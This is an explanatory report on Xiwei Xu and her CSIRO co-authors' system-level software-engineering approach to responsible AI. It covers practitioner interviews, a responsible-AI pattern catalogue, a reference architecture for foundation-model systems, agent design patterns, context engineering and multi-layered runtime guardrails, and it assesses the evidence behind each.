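# Xiwei Xu's software-engineering approach to AI safety and responsible AI

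## Who is Xiwei Xu, and what do she and her co-authors argue?

Xiwei (Sherry) Xu is a Principal Research Scientist at Data61, the digital and AI research arm of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Her field is software architecture, the study of how the parts of a software system divide up work and connect to one another. Much of her earlier research was on blockchains, shared ledgers that let organisations keep common records without a central record-keeper they all have to trust. According to her CSIRO staff profile, *Dr Sherry Xu*, she won a Most Influential Paper Award in 2026 for "The Blockchain as a Software Connector", and she now works mainly on AI agents and other systems built around large AI models. She also holds adjunct posts at the University of Tasmania and UNSW Sydney. Her main co-authors on responsible AI are Qinghua Lu and Liming Zhu. Lu leads CSIRO's Software Systems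 Research Group, according to CSIRO's *Dr Qinghua Lu*; Xu led it in 2023, and older biographies still give her that title. Zhu, a co-author of the blockchain paper, is a Research Director at CSIRO and a former head of Data61, according to CSIRO's *Dr Liming Zhu*. The three, with several colleagues, argue that safety and ethics are properties of whole AI systems, and that engineers have to design, test and monitor them at that level.

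The argument depends on the difference between a model and a system. An AI model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system is the whole product, including one or more models, other software, data, tools, interfaces and the people who operate it. In an email spam filter, the model estimates the chance that a message is junk. The rest of the system includes the cut-off above which a message counts as junk, the folder where it ends up, the button for rescuing it and the staff who deal with complaints. If the model mistakenly gives a job offer a high junk score, the harm depends on the rest of the system. The user loses a little time if the system moves the message to a junk folder, but may lose the job if the system deletes it at once. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes a similar distinction, describing an AI system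 as a combination of models and components such as user interfaces or content filters.

A system's lifecycle runs from requirements and design through testing and deployment to monitoring and retirement. Responsible AI means developing and using AI so that it meets ethical and legal requirements such as fairness, privacy, safety and accountability. Model alignment means making a model's own behaviour and goals match what its developers or users intend, mainly through training.

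### The argument of the 2021 chapter

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021) argued in *AI and Ethics* that engineers cannot build from AI principles alone. Governments, companies and research institutions had by then issued nearly a hundred sets of principles, with a fair amount of agreement on the core. Australia's set has eight, and the first is that AI systems should "benefit individuals, society and the environment". Somebody has to operationalise such a principle, that is, turn it into something a team can build and check. AI is a much younger field than medicine and lacks its professional norms, legal accountability, duties to the patient and proven methods for getting from principle to practice.

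Researchers had also tried to define some principles mathematically and design procedures that achieve them. Fairness, for instance, can be defined as equal error rates across groups. These methods clean the training data, constrain the learning, adjust the finished model or correct its predictions. Zhu and colleagues object that they cover only the few principles that can be quantified, such as privacy and fairness. Nobody has a formula for political self-determination, which the chapter lists as a neglected value. Most of the methods are also too complicated to explain to people with little mathematics, and they are not connected to the ordinary work of gathering requirements and designing software.

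People use AI where they want a machine to find its own way to an objective, sometimes without explicit human guidance. The most important premise in Zhu and colleagues' argument is that specifying every goal, side-effect and constraint for such a machine in full detail is "impossible (not simply hard)". They identify this with the value alignment problem, which is how to ensure that a system optimising some objective produces results that people want in all respects. For example, a routing program whose only objective is fast delivery will send lorries past a school at home time unless someone forbids it, and someone would also have to add rules for hospitals and other such places.

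This premise is stronger than the support for it. The impossibility comes from a definition of AI, not a proof, and ordinary software rarely has a complete specification either. But the argument still works with the weaker claim that an autonomous system will meet situations its designers did not foresee and will act in them without asking.

A proof that a system meets its specification doesn't cover what the specification omits. No other single measure can guarantee a good outcome either, so Zhu and colleagues combine mathematical guarantees, where they are available, with other safeguards. Some of these are part of the product, such as a feature that lets a person overrule a decision, or a record of where data and code came from. Others are part of the development process, such as an ethics board, staff training, or an agreed procedure for settling conflicts between privacy and accuracy.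 Monitoring after deployment is critical because it can catch side effects that nobody listed in advance. As a rule of thumb, the chapter recommends relying mainly on product mechanisms where engineers can define and measure a principle, and on process where they cannot.

The scheme is least convincing for the broadest principles. In the chapter, Zhu and colleagues first treat wellbeing and human-centred values as software qualities, like reliability, and later as functions the system has to perform. They concede that it is hard to show that a system adequately fulfils either principle.

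### Trust and trustworthiness

People may still refuse to use a system that satisfies every principle, or may rely on one that satisfies none. In the chapter, Zhu and colleagues account for this by separating trustworthiness, which concerns what a system will in fact do, from trust, which is a person's opinion of it. They define trust as a person's subjective estimate, at time t₀, of the probability that the system will behave as he or she prefers at a later time t₁. Because people often speak of trust as a yes-or-no matter, Zhu and colleagues add a threshold above which the person relies on the system and accepts the harm if it fails.

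The estimate can be too low or too high. Someone who puts the probability at 0.6 when it is really 0.95 gives up a useful tool, and someone who makes the opposite error takes a risk without knowing it. The aim is an accurate estimate, which means a lower one if people overtrust the system. Evidence therefore has to suit its audience. An AI expert can assess an algorithm, but members of the public have no use for it and may do better to rely on a third party who inspects the system on their behalf.

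Zhu and colleagues applied the distinction to their own project, a model that predicted crop yields from satellite data and the records of individual farms. Because the farmers owned most of the farm data, the team used federated learning, in which local servers trained versions of the model on local data and a central server combined the resulting models without collecting the data. This made the system more trustworthy on privacy, but the team found the technique difficult to explain to farmers. By the team's account, the farmers came to accept it because they already trusted the team and understood that their data never left the local server and that the system used strong encryption.

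The exercise also showed that the team had considered misuse of the data but not misuse of the predictions, and that although farmers could withdraw and have their data deleted, this would not immediately remove the data's influence on the model. The team applied its framework only in retrospect and reported no measurements of trust, so the project illustrates the framework but does not test it.

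### What 21 practitioners reported

In *Software Engineering for Responsible AI*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2021), with Xu as third author, examined whether developers really work in the way the chapter criticises. They interviewed 21 scientists and engineers between February and April 2021. Ten worked mainly in computer science, six in health and biosecurity, and five in land and water. The median interview lasted about 37 minutes. Everyone received a summary of Australia's eight principles beforehand, and the researchers then recorded which principles came up.

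| Principle | Interviews in which it came up (of 21) |
|---|---|
| Reliability and safety | 19 |
| Transparency and explainability | 18 |
| Privacy protection and security | 17 |
| Accountability | 13 |
| Human, societal and environmental wellbeing | 11 |
| Fairness | 10 |
| Contestability (a way to challenge the system's decisions) | 8 |
| Human-centred values (rights, diversity, autonomy) | 3 |

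These counts measure what interviewees talked about, which may differ from what their teams did. They only partly fit the chapter's account. Reliability and privacy have established engineering methods and came up often, while human-centred values have few and hardly came up. But fairness, which has plenty of algorithms, came up in fewer than half of the interviews.

In the answers about working habits, one participant described a lengthy privacy impact assessment. Lu and colleagues judged this type of exercise "done-once-and-forget", and too little for a system that keeps learning. Projects set broad aims, such as better yield forecasts for a species of grass, instead of requirements that anyone could verify. When two principles conflicted, developers usually followed one and overrode the other instead of letting stakeholders choose. Participants strongly wanted monitoring after deployment.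 One from a clinical project pointed out that a model built on ten-year-old data no longer represents the current risks of a disease.

The most important finding for the system-level view is that combining AI and non-AI components creates new behaviour, so a team has to consider ethics for both the components and the connections between them. The interviews support this only modestly. Lu and colleagues reach it largely by reasoning about how AI systems fit together, and the comment they quote, that the AI "had to sit within the system", doesn't describe any particular behaviour. Another participant gave a better example, a drone that doesn't respond when its remote pilot flicks the switch to disable it. The cause could be a failed radio link, in which case a part with no AI in it would have removed the human control that the designers had provided.

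The sample limits what the study can show. All 21 participants worked for one national science agency, apparently the authors' own, and joined through a call for participants or a colleague's recommendation. Most worked on research projects and developed models. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the views may not be representative, though they believe the study generalises to most teams that develop AI systems. That claim seems too broad, since a company that runs a product for millions of customers has different staff and different pressures. The sample also weakens another finding, that the projects had neglected system-level architecture, because people who build models would probably have little to say about it.

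### The 2022 roadmap

After consulting practitioners, the group reviewed 159 studies for *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), with Xu again as third author. They kept papers that presented concrete solutions, excluded discussions of high-level frameworks, and grouped the solutions under governance, process and system.

Governance applies to industries, organisations and project teams. For an industry, a government can open a regulatory sandbox, a time-limited space for trying out a new technology, as Singapore did for autonomous vehicles. An organisation can set up an ethics committee or write responsible AI into its chief executive's contract. A team can recruit people of different backgrounds and keep the developers of AI and non-AI parts in close contact.

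The process perspective follows the system's lifecycle. Each ethical requirement should be traceable back to the people who asked for it and forward to the design, the code and the tests. At the design stage, a team can lower risk by having the system act automatically less often and instead suggest decisions for a person to approve. The team can also release a new version to a small group of users, which limits the damage from an error, and make the system's actions reversible. Once the system is running, the team should check outcomes as well as outputs. For a medical system, this means checking whether it brought the intended benefit as well as whether its predictions were accurate.

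From the system perspective, engineers design AI and non-AI components together. The roadmap includes a switch for turning the AI component off, and an "ethical black box" that records sensor data, decisions and their effects so that investigators can later establish who was responsible. The roadmap presents these designs as patterns, meaning documented, reusable solutions to recurring problems, which the group later expanded into a full catalogue. One pattern, the continuous validator, checks a running system against ethical metrics chosen in advance. Lu and colleagues note that it is difficult to use for ethical risks that are hard to quantify. The 2021 chapter turned to monitoring because nobody can specify everything beforehand in an ethical algorithm, but an automatic monitor also detects only what somebody has specified. People can notice problems it misses, and the roadmap gives users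 a channel for reporting complaints and near misses.

The review included papers that offered a concrete solution, whether or not anyone had shown that it worked, so readers can learn little about effectiveness from the figure of 159. Lu and colleagues also believe that software engineers are the key force in this research, because what finally reaches society is a system, though they accept that the work also needs social scientists and other specialists. Zhu later gave a solo keynote on software engineering as the "linchpin" of responsible AI.

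### Xu on trust debt and explainability debt

Xu presented her own views in a keynote at TechDebt 2023, a conference held in Melbourne that May. The programmer Ward Cunningham coined the metaphor of technical debt in the early 1990s to describe the extra work a team faces later when it takes a shortcut in its software now. Xu extended the idea to AI. A single organisation once controlled a whole system, she observed, but a system may now rely on data and models from other organisations, which may not be entirely trustworthy. She called one resulting burden "trust debt". Her blockchain research deals with a similar problem, in which organisations have to work together without a party they all trust.

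Xu argued that "explainability debt" arises because people continue to use complex models that perform better, even though these models may never be fully explainable. Some participants in the 2021 interviews had taken a more relaxed view, that people need explanations only until they know a system's risks. Xu's term implies that the problem remains for as long as the model is in use.

The debt metaphor fits trust better than explainability. A team can reduce trust debt by checking a supplier's data or changing supplier, but it cannot eliminate explainability debt if the model can never be fully explained. In that case, it can replace the model with a simpler one and accept weaker performance, as one team in the interview study did, or keep the model and limit the harm through monitoring and human override.

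## How do the patterns turn ethical principles into engineering work?

In *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), with Xu as third author, expanded the 2022 roadmap into a reference work for people who build, buy or regulate AI systems. They searched academic papers and "grey literature", which companies, governments and other organisations publish outside journals, because many industry practices never appear in academic papers. They combined search terms for AI, solutions and responsibility, and took most of the responsibility terms from Australia's eight principles. They excluded work that discussed only high-level principles or only algorithms. The search ended on 31 July 2022, four months before the release of ChatGPT, and produced 205 academic items and 69 grey items, with Microsoft's 13 tools counted as one item.

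A practice became a pattern when the researchers could describe it apart from the project it came from. Several papers, for example, used federated learning to protect private data. The researchers turned this into the "federated learner", a component that an architect can add to other systems. They wrote up each pattern under the same seven headings: context, problem, solution, benefits, drawbacks, related patterns and known uses. The online version, CSIRO's *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, adds fields such as the intended users and the relevant ethical principles.

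### Governance, process and product

The catalogue keeps the roadmap's three groups but calls the system patterns "product patterns". One governance pattern is the role-level accountability contract, a formal agreement on who is responsible for what if a system misbehaves. In a preprint of the catalogue, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) suggest that the contract keeps developers thinking about ethics at every step, but warn that it may cause employees stress.

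The verifiable ethical requirement is a process pattern in which a team rewrites a principle as a requirement that a person or machine can check. If nobody can tell whether the system meets the requirement, the team should revise or remove it. Taken literally, this rule could eliminate requirements about human-centred values, but a team can keep them by having a panel of users judge the result, since a person's check counts.

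One product pattern is the multi-model decision maker, in which several different models perform the same task. The system accepts either the majority answer or only a unanimous one, and a person can review the outputs and make the final decision.

The number of patterns depends on the version. In *Developing Responsible Chatbots for Financial Services*, Lu, Luo and colleagues (2023) counted 63 in February 2023 (24 governance, 17 process and 22 product patterns), although their list has only 21 product patterns. The journal version has 55 by its headings, because it lists only 14 product patterns. It omits seven techniques for fairness, privacy and explainability, such as adding random noise to data. The group's book, *Responsible AI: Best Practices for Creating Trustworthy AI Systems*, by Lu, Zhu, Jon Whittle and Xu, covers these subjects separately. CSIRO dates the book to 2023, but the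 publisher's page gives 1 February 2024.

Microsoft, Google, IBM, Meta and Amazon had the most tools in the review, with 40 between them. Lu and colleagues matched each tool to the principles it serves, linking two to contestability and none to wellbeing or human-centred values. Human-centred values also came up least in the group's interviews with practitioners.

### Tracing a harmful decision

Multi-level co-versioning is a good pattern to examine in detail because it deals directly with the connections between a model and the rest of the system. The entry below is shortened from CSIRO's *Multi-Level Co-Versioning*.

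| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Context | AI systems change often because they depend on data, so versions of data, models, code and other software multiply |
| Problem | How can a team track the way these parts change together? |
| Solution | Record what went into each model, and which model ran with which other software |
| Benefits | Traceability throughout the lifecycle; a way to find who is accountable |
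| Drawbacks | Extra development cost; difficulty of capturing every dependency |
| Related patterns | Close coupling of AI and non-AI development; co-versioning registry; federated learner |
| Known uses | MLflow Model Registry, an Amazon tracking tool, Data Version Control |

Suppose a hospital has a system that reads patients' vital signs and flags those who urgently need a doctor. Developers retrain the model on 3 March. On 20 March, staff notice that the system has been missing patients with a fever, and they suspect the new model.

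The team first looks up which release of the system was running on the wards, which model it contained and which versions of the other software ran with it. It then traces the model back to its training data, code and settings, and compares each with the last version that worked. The new training data may have left out a ward. Or the model may be fine, and temperature readings may be arriving six hours late because of a 5 March update to the software that delivers them, which a history of the model alone would not include.

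Version numbers alone don't identify the people responsible, so each entry also has to name whoever made the change and whoever approved it. The hospital must already have settled who is responsible for what, which is the purpose of the accountability contract. To learn what the system decided about a particular patient, the team also needs a log of decisions, such as the ethical black box from the roadmap.

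The known uses support only part of this pattern. Lu and colleagues note that the industry tools they list focus on the supply chain, meaning the data, code and settings that go into a model. The other part, the record of which model ran with which software, would reveal the hospital's late readings.

Xu had worked on this problem before. *Dependency Tracking for Risk Mitigation in Machine Learning (ML) Systems* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposed a system that uses a blockchain to record how models and their datasets change together. A team can trace a model back to its data during development, and can also trace individual predictions once the system is running. The team can see the dependencies through a graph database, which stores items and the links between them. Xu and colleagues tested whether the design was technically feasible, using models that distinguish beef from different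 Australian farms. If a buyer disputed the origin of some beef, the team could use the record to trace the prediction to the model and datasets behind it.

Nobody can quietly rewrite an immutable record after something has gone wrong. This matters most when several organisations supply data and models and each has a reason to blame the others. But if a developer registers the wrong dataset, the blockchain will preserve the mistake, and someone has to notice it and add a correction. The organisations also have to run the shared ledger and agree on what goes into it. A single company with reliable logs may need only ordinary version control, perhaps with a copy held by an auditor.

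Immutability can also conflict with privacy. A farmer who withdraws from a project may want the farm's data deleted, which is impossible if the data are on the blockchain. Engineers can instead keep the data elsewhere and store only a hash on the blockchain, which is a short fingerprint computed from the data. After deletion the hash remains, but nobody can inspect the dataset to find out what was wrong with it.

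Without such records, auditors have to reconstruct dependencies afterwards. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) describes an attempt to do this for current language models. The resulting graph has 9,112 links, of which 1,654 lead to the investigation's four targets. Auditors can query the graph instead of searching documents by hand, and can check each answer against its attached source.

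### The case of the bank chatbot

The group tried out the catalogue on chatbots for financial services. Lu, Luo and colleagues, who included Xu and a researcher at the Australian bank Westpac, examined how a chatbot is developed on IBM's Watson Assistant platform. Subject experts write likely customer questions and their answers, which developers then enter into the platform. The researchers recommended a risk assessment at every stage, along with more specific patterns.

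| Stage | Examples of risks | Examples of patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Unethical purpose; offensive name or tone | Ethical user story; verifiable requirement |
| Design | Biased or sensitive training data; experts with similar backgrounds | Diverse team; explanations for users |
| Implementation | Configuration errors; insecure data storage | AI mode switcher; co-versioning registry |
| Testing | Ethical problems in the test cases | Assessment of test cases; ethical acceptance testing |
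| Deployment | Greater harm as more people use the chatbot | Gradual release; standardised reporting |
| Monitoring | Wrong metrics; unethical answers; biased feedback | Ethical black box; independent oversight |

Some of the risks come from ordinary working conditions. The best training questions would come from real customers, for instance in call-centre logs, but these are hard to get, so the bank's experts make up questions themselves. If the experts all have similar backgrounds, they may miss the way other customers speak, a risk the diverse team pattern addresses. The AI mode switcher is used here only to control changes that the platform proposes to its own configuration. A developer has to approve these changes before they reach customers.

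In one example, an ethical user story records that an Indigenous customer wants a chatbot to answer in English and in an Indigenous language. The team turns this into a requirement that every response come with language options, including an Indigenous one, and an acceptance test can then check that the options exist. The requirement is much more concrete than the principle "respect diversity", but it is still incomplete. Australia has many Indigenous languages, so the team has to choose which to offer, and a chatbot that translates poorly would still pass a test that checks only whether the options exist.

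The case shows that the researchers could match patterns to risks at each stage. They also found gaps in the catalogue and added two patterns, blind testing and k-fold cross-validation. In k-fold cross-validation, developers train a model repeatedly, each time holding back a different part of the data for testing. The researchers did not compare complaints, errors or harm with and without the patterns. Most of the authors had also built the catalogue, so the case is little evidence of whether a bank's own staff would choose the same patterns or apply them well.

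### Use, adoption and effect

Lu and colleagues describe the patterns as generalised from "successful case studies". This is a reasonable way to collect ideas but a weak way to test them, because a practice may be just as common in projects that failed. The known uses have the same limitation, since Lu and colleagues found some of them in the review and others by searching specifically for examples. One known use of the AI mode switcher is Baidu's self-driving minibus, in which staff can take over by braking. This shows that the control exists, but not whether staff brake in time often enough to make passengers safer.

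Xu and her colleagues wrote in 2024 that they still planned to validate the catalogue's usefulness and effectiveness in industrial projects. In a related CSIRO project, *Operationalising Responsible AI*, researchers plan to assess a team's risks, develop tools to reduce them and then evaluate the tools, but the project description contains no results. Researchers could test co-versioning fairly easily by planting the same faults in similar systems and measuring how long teams with and without the registry take to find them. Testing an ethics committee would be much harder, because serious incidents are rare and companies that set up committees may already be more careful than others.

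Official endorsement would not show how the patterns turn principles into engineering work, and the evidence for it is less clear than CSIRO suggests. According to CSIRO's staff profile *Qinghua Lu*, the National AI Centre's Digital Pathways and the national framework for AI assurance in government both adopted the catalogue. The Australian Government's *National framework for the assurance of AI in government* (2024) credits Data61 and the industry department with developing Australia's AI Ethics Framework, first published in 2019. This confirms Data61's part in the principles, but not CSIRO's claim that the government adopted the catalogue.

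The group has other links to government guidance. CSIRO's Data61 (2025) lists two versions of Australia's AI Safety Standards among the research group's government projects. CSIRO (2025) reports that it developed *Guidance for AI Adoption* with the National AI Centre. The guidance sets out six practices for organisations new to AI, but CSIRO does not mention the catalogue in its account.

### Checklists and conflicting principles

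A team can also adopt a pattern in name only. In the chatbot paper, Lu and colleagues observe that organisations rely heavily on project teams to assess themselves, often with checklists and information sheets. A team in a hurry could treat the pattern catalogue as a checklist too, and mark the ethics committee as done even if it never rejects anything.

In *Connecting principles and practice*, an opinion article for the Australian policy institute CEDA, Zhu argues that a pattern includes not only instructions but also its costs, its disadvantages and the situations it suits, whereas people often promote best practices as good for everyone. Many entries in the catalogue do list drawbacks. Lu and colleagues warn, for example, that a code of ethics depends on individuals doing the right thing with little enforcement, and that an ethics committee may lack the expertise to judge a particular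 case.

The warnings are uneven, however. The homogeneous redundancy pattern uses identical AI components and accepts a result only if they agree. This can catch a broken sensor or processor, but two copies of the same model will usually make the same mistake on the same input, so their agreement could give false reassurance. The journal article does not mention this drawback. The multi-model decision maker reduces the problem by using different models, though models trained on similar data can still share errors.

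Lu and colleagues also link patterns so that one can make up for another's weaknesses, and recommend reassessing risks throughout a system's life. The hospital team can learn from the links that co-versioning works better if the AI and software teams share a registry, and repeated assessment can catch a problem that appeared after launch. But a team can also repeat the assessment every month as a formality. Independent oversight is a stronger safeguard because the reviewers have less reason to approve the work, although Lu and colleagues acknowledge that it fails if the reviewers are not independent enough.

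Conflicts between principles are harder to deal with, because the catalogue has no pattern specifically for choosing which principle to favour. Lu later worked on this problem without Xu in *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Schleiger et al., 2024), which compares five approaches. The crudest is to pick the dominant principle. The second is to override a principle and add safeguards to limit the damage, and the third is to draw a diagram of how each design choice affects each principle. The fourth ranks designs by a weighted score. The fifth uses a set of conditions from medical ethics for overriding a principle, such as having no morally better alternative.

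The weighted score shows why a formula cannot settle the matter. Each design gets a score sᵢ between 0 and 1 on each characteristic i, and each characteristic gets a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. The total is

S = Σ wᵢsᵢ

A bank might have to choose between identifying customers by voice alone and by voice and face together. Suppose voice alone scores 0.7 for accuracy and 0.9 for privacy, while the combination scores 0.9 and 0.5. With equal weights, voice alone wins by 0.8 to 0.7. With weights of 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for privacy, the combination wins by 0.82 to 0.74. The combination wins whenever the weight on accuracy is above two-thirds, but the formula doesn't determine what that weight should be.

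Sanderson and colleagues accept that such weights can be subjective and that no single approach will suit every organisation. They recommend that teams look for conflicts early, set priorities, and justify and document each decision. A customer who objects to the face scan could then challenge the reasons the bank gave for it.

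## How does the approach apply to systems built on foundation models?

Co-versioning lets a team trace a faulty model back to its training data if the team has that data. Many teams now have neither the data nor the model, because they build on a foundation model that another company runs on its own computers and rents out. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. The team can't inspect its training or retrain it to correct a fault, and the provider may replace it with a new version. The team therefore has to put its safety measures into the parts of the system it controls.

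*A Reference Architecture for Designing Foundation Model based Systems* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), on which Xu was third author, compares three ways of obtaining a model. An organisation that trains its own model controls the data and the training, but at a very high cost. One that uses an external model pays far less, but can influence the answers only through what it sends with each question, such as instructions, examples and passages from its own documents. The third way is to fine-tune an external model by training it further on the organisation's own data, though faults from the original training may remain.

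External models also spread responsibility. If the system gives harmful advice, its owner, the model's provider and the suppliers of outside tools may all share the blame. Lu and colleagues therefore want a record of every component's inputs and outputs. The record can't show why the model gave an answer, but investigators can use it to check whether the error was already in the instructions or documents the model received.

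### One request through the reference architecture

A reference architecture is a template showing which components a class of systems needs and how they connect. A guardrail is a component outside the model that checks or blocks inputs, outputs or actions while the system runs. An AI agent is a system in which a foundation model plans and takes actions through tools.

Suppose a scientist wants to detect sick cattle from farm photographs and asks an assistant what could go wrong with the project. An architect following the template could arrange the components like this:

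| Step | Component | What it does with the question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Context engineering | Gathers background, such as the project plan open on the scientist's screen |
| 2 | Continuous risk assessor | Estimates the risk of the request, and can change or reject it |
| 3 | Input guardrails | Remove the farmers' names before any text goes to the model's provider |
| 4 | Prompt optimiser | Puts the question and its background into a standard template |
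| 5 | Coordinator agent | Uses the foundation model to divide the work, for example into finding past incidents and listing risks |
| 6 | Worker agents | Search the organisation's documents and call outside tools |
| 7 | Intermediate guardrails | Check the retrieved passages and the use of tools |
| 8 | Verifier | Checks the draft answer against set requirements |
| 9 | Output guardrails | Hold back or correct an answer that fails |
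| 10 | "Think aloud" component | Shows the scientist the main steps behind the answer |
| Throughout | AgentOps log | Records what each component received and produced, with the time |

The team can do some of this work before the system receives a question by keeping a bill of materials for every component it buys. The bill records where the component and its parts came from, and the system can refuse to call a tool that lacks one.

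The verifier in step 8 can be a person or another model. Answers are faster and cheaper without one, so Lu and colleagues recommend a verifier where mistakes would be serious and periodic checks elsewhere. They say the verifier should go through a model's reasoning in steps because it is hard to verify all at once.

To evaluate the template, Lu and colleagues compared it with a chatbot that their own group had built on GPT-4 to advise scientists about AI risks. The chatbot rejects questions on other subjects, retrieves material from a database of AI incidents and from the pattern catalogue, and records conversations. A human expert can edit its answers. Because these features matched components in the template, Lu and colleagues concluded that the architecture is "complete and usable". The comparison is better evidence that the architecture is usable than that it is complete, because one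 chatbot from the same group isn't enough to establish which components other systems would need. The team was also still building its registry of bills of materials.

In the same work, Lu and colleagues expect foundation models to absorb most of the components around them. They recommend small, separate components with adapters, so that a team can remove each one when a new model can perform its function. This makes the system easier to maintain. But the prediction is a problem for the system-level approach, because if the model also replaces the verifier, it will be checking its own output. A team may have good reason to keep a separate verifier even after the model can do the same checks more cheaply.

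### Designing an agent and evaluating the design

An agent makes some decisions that a designer would once have made in advance, such as which steps to take and which tools to use. *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2024), which Xu co-wrote, presents 18 patterns for designing agents and a decision model for choosing between them.

Two of the patterns differ in how the agent finds out what its user wants. A passive goal creator works from what the user types, while a proactive goal creator also uses clues such as screen recordings, mouse clicks and gestures, and suggests a goal itself. The passive version collects less information about the user, but the agent has to guess what a vague request means. The proactive version saves the user some explaining, but it requires constant observation and gives the agent more autonomy. For example, if a user opens a resignation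 letter template to help a friend, the agent may start looking for job vacancies.

*AgentArcEval* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which Xu also co-authored, proposes a method for evaluating an agent's architecture. It adapts an established method in which architects and stakeholders examine a design by working through imagined situations. The evaluators first identify the agent's goals and the rules that apply to it, then write scenarios, rank them and look for weaknesses in the design. They repeat the analysis once the agent is running, because its memory, tools and behaviour can change.

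Each scenario specifies a source, a stimulus, the circumstances, the affected components, the desired response and a measure of success. Lu and colleagues provide 11 general scenarios, one for each quality from accuracy to contestability, for teams to adapt to their own agents. They based the scenarios on three deployed agents and a literature review, and kept only situations that had occurred in practice.

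They tried the method on Luna, an assistant for Australian tax professionals. In one scenario, a professional disputes Luna's advice on retirement savings. Luna has to log the complaint and send it to a tax expert, and the target is to resolve every such case within 48 hours. The original design removed private information only from users' questions. After the evaluation, the team responded to its findings by putting guardrails on all components and adding a log covering the whole system and a memory for users' corrections.

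Another change shows how efficiency can conflict with keeping answers current. To save time and money, Luna would reuse an earlier answer when someone asked a similar question, with a target response time of under one second. Since the law might have changed in the meantime, the team added a check against current legal information. But the team had copied the legislation into the system only once and updated the tax office's rulings weekly, so the check can't detect a change that hasn't reached Luna's own copy.

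The case study is qualitative. Its figures, such as 95% accuracy and the filtering of 99% of sensitive data, are targets, and Lu and colleagues do not report whether Luna met them or performed better after the redesign. Two of the authors worked for Empathetic AI, the company behind Luna. The project team selected seven of the 11 qualities as relevant, leaving out safety and security. The study is reasonable evidence that the method helps a team find gaps in a design, but it does not test whether the resulting agent is safer.

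### Xu's file system for context

Builders who can't change a model can still decide what information it receives. *Everything is Context* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) covers context engineering, the work of selecting, storing and governing this information. The paper starts from three limitations of language models: they can process only a limited amount of text at once, retain nothing between sessions by themselves, and may give different answers to the same question.

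Their design borrows the Unix operating system's principle that "everything is a file." Documents, databases, tools, past conversations and people's notes appear in one tree of folders, and an agent can list, read, write and search them with the same few commands. Each item has metadata such as its origin, its date and who may use it. A team can replace the database behind a folder without rewriting the agent.

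Xu and colleagues divide the stored context into three parts:

- **History** is a permanent record of every input, output and intermediate step, including the time and the version of the model.
- **Memory** contains summaries, facts and user preferences taken from the history. The system can revise them, and each one keeps a link to its source.
- **The scratchpad** holds working notes for a single task. Afterwards the system can delete them, archive them or move useful parts into memory.

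Three further components move information between this store and the model. Suppose the cattle scientist returns in June to a project she discussed with the assistant in March. The constructor selects the relevant conversations and documents, leaves out anything she isn't allowed to see, and compresses the rest to fit the model's input limit. It also writes a manifest listing what it included, what it excluded and why. The loader, which Xu and colleagues also call the updater, passes this material to the model and replaces outdated pieces during a long session. The evaluator compares the answer with its sources and saves verified information to memory. If its confidence is low or it finds a contradiction, it sends the answer to a person for review.

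The manifest is the most useful part of the design for someone who can't look inside the model. If the assistant fails to account for one farmer's refusal to share photographs, the team can use the manifest to check whether the constructor left the refusal out or the model received it but didn't apply it. The team can fix an omission by correcting the selection rules, but if the model received the refusal, the team needs another safeguard, such as a guardrail that blocks access to that farmer's folder.

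Xu and colleagues log every change to the stored context, so a team can replay a session and reverse a bad update. They also say the system can compress old history but must never delete it, which conflicts with privacy just as an immutable blockchain does. If the evaluator approves a false statement for memory, later answers may rely on it until someone notices.

In this design, people act mainly as curators, who add and organise knowledge that the model lacks, and verifiers, who correct its answers. The system stores the corrections as context for later tasks. For example, a veterinarian could add a note that a particular breed normally stands with its head low, and the assistant could use the note from then on.

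Xu and colleagues built the design into AIGNE, an open-source framework for making agents, and give two examples. One is a chatbot that saves its conversations and a profile of the user so that it can continue from an earlier session. The other connects an agent to GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code, and lets it search projects and list reported problems as if they were files. The examples show that the design can work as software, but they do not test the human review or measure safety outcomes, such as the number of false answers or unauthorised actions.

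### Testing the whole system and adding layers

Xu's colleagues Xia, Zhu, Lu and Zhenchang Xing address how to test such systems in *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (2024), which applies the distinction between models and systems to evaluation. A self-parking car, for example, has to steer precisely and avoid obstacles as well as recognise objects. The framework tests the data, the model, the non-AI components and the guardrails separately, then tests the whole system with its tools and users. It also assigns evaluations to the different organisations involved, since the company that trains a model may know little about how a customer will use it.

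The framework has two gaps that matter for the system-level view. Xia and Zhu leave aside the integration of AI and non-AI components, although they call it critical and the group's 2021 interview study had identified it as a source of new behaviour. Tests of the whole system may still catch integration problems. Xia and Zhu also assess guardrails by whether they transfer to other systems, can be customised, make sense to people and follow standards, but a guardrail could do well on all four criteria and still miss most failures.

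*Designing Multi-layered Runtime Guardrails for Foundation Model Based Agents* (Shamsujjoha, Lu and colleagues, 2024), also written without Xu, is based on the premise that any one guardrail will miss something. The researchers reviewed 32 studies and classified guardrails by what they do, such as blocking, correcting or asking a person, and by what they protect, such as a prompt, a plan or a tool. They then combined the guardrails according to the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which each layer has holes that the next may cover.

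How much the extra layers help depends on whether their holes line up. Let Mᵢ mean that layer i misses a failure. The probability that three layers all miss it is

P(all miss) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × P(M₃ | M₁ and M₂)

where P(M₂ | M₁) is the probability that the second layer misses a failure that the first has already missed. If each layer misses 10% of failures and the misses are independent, the result is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so only 0.1% of failures get through. If all three miss the same cases, 10% get through, and the second and third layers add nothing. There are also cases in between. If each later layer misses half of what reaches it, the result is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%. Out of 1,000 failures, the three cases let through 1, 100 and 25.

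A team that tests each layer separately will measure 10% every time and can't tell these cases apart. It has to test all the layers on the same set of failures and record which ones each layer misses. Layers are likely to miss the same failures if they use the same foundation model, like the identical components in the homogeneous redundancy pattern, or if they depend on the same incomplete log. Combining a model with fixed rules makes this less likely. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies the same concern about correlated failures to safety techniques for AI in general.

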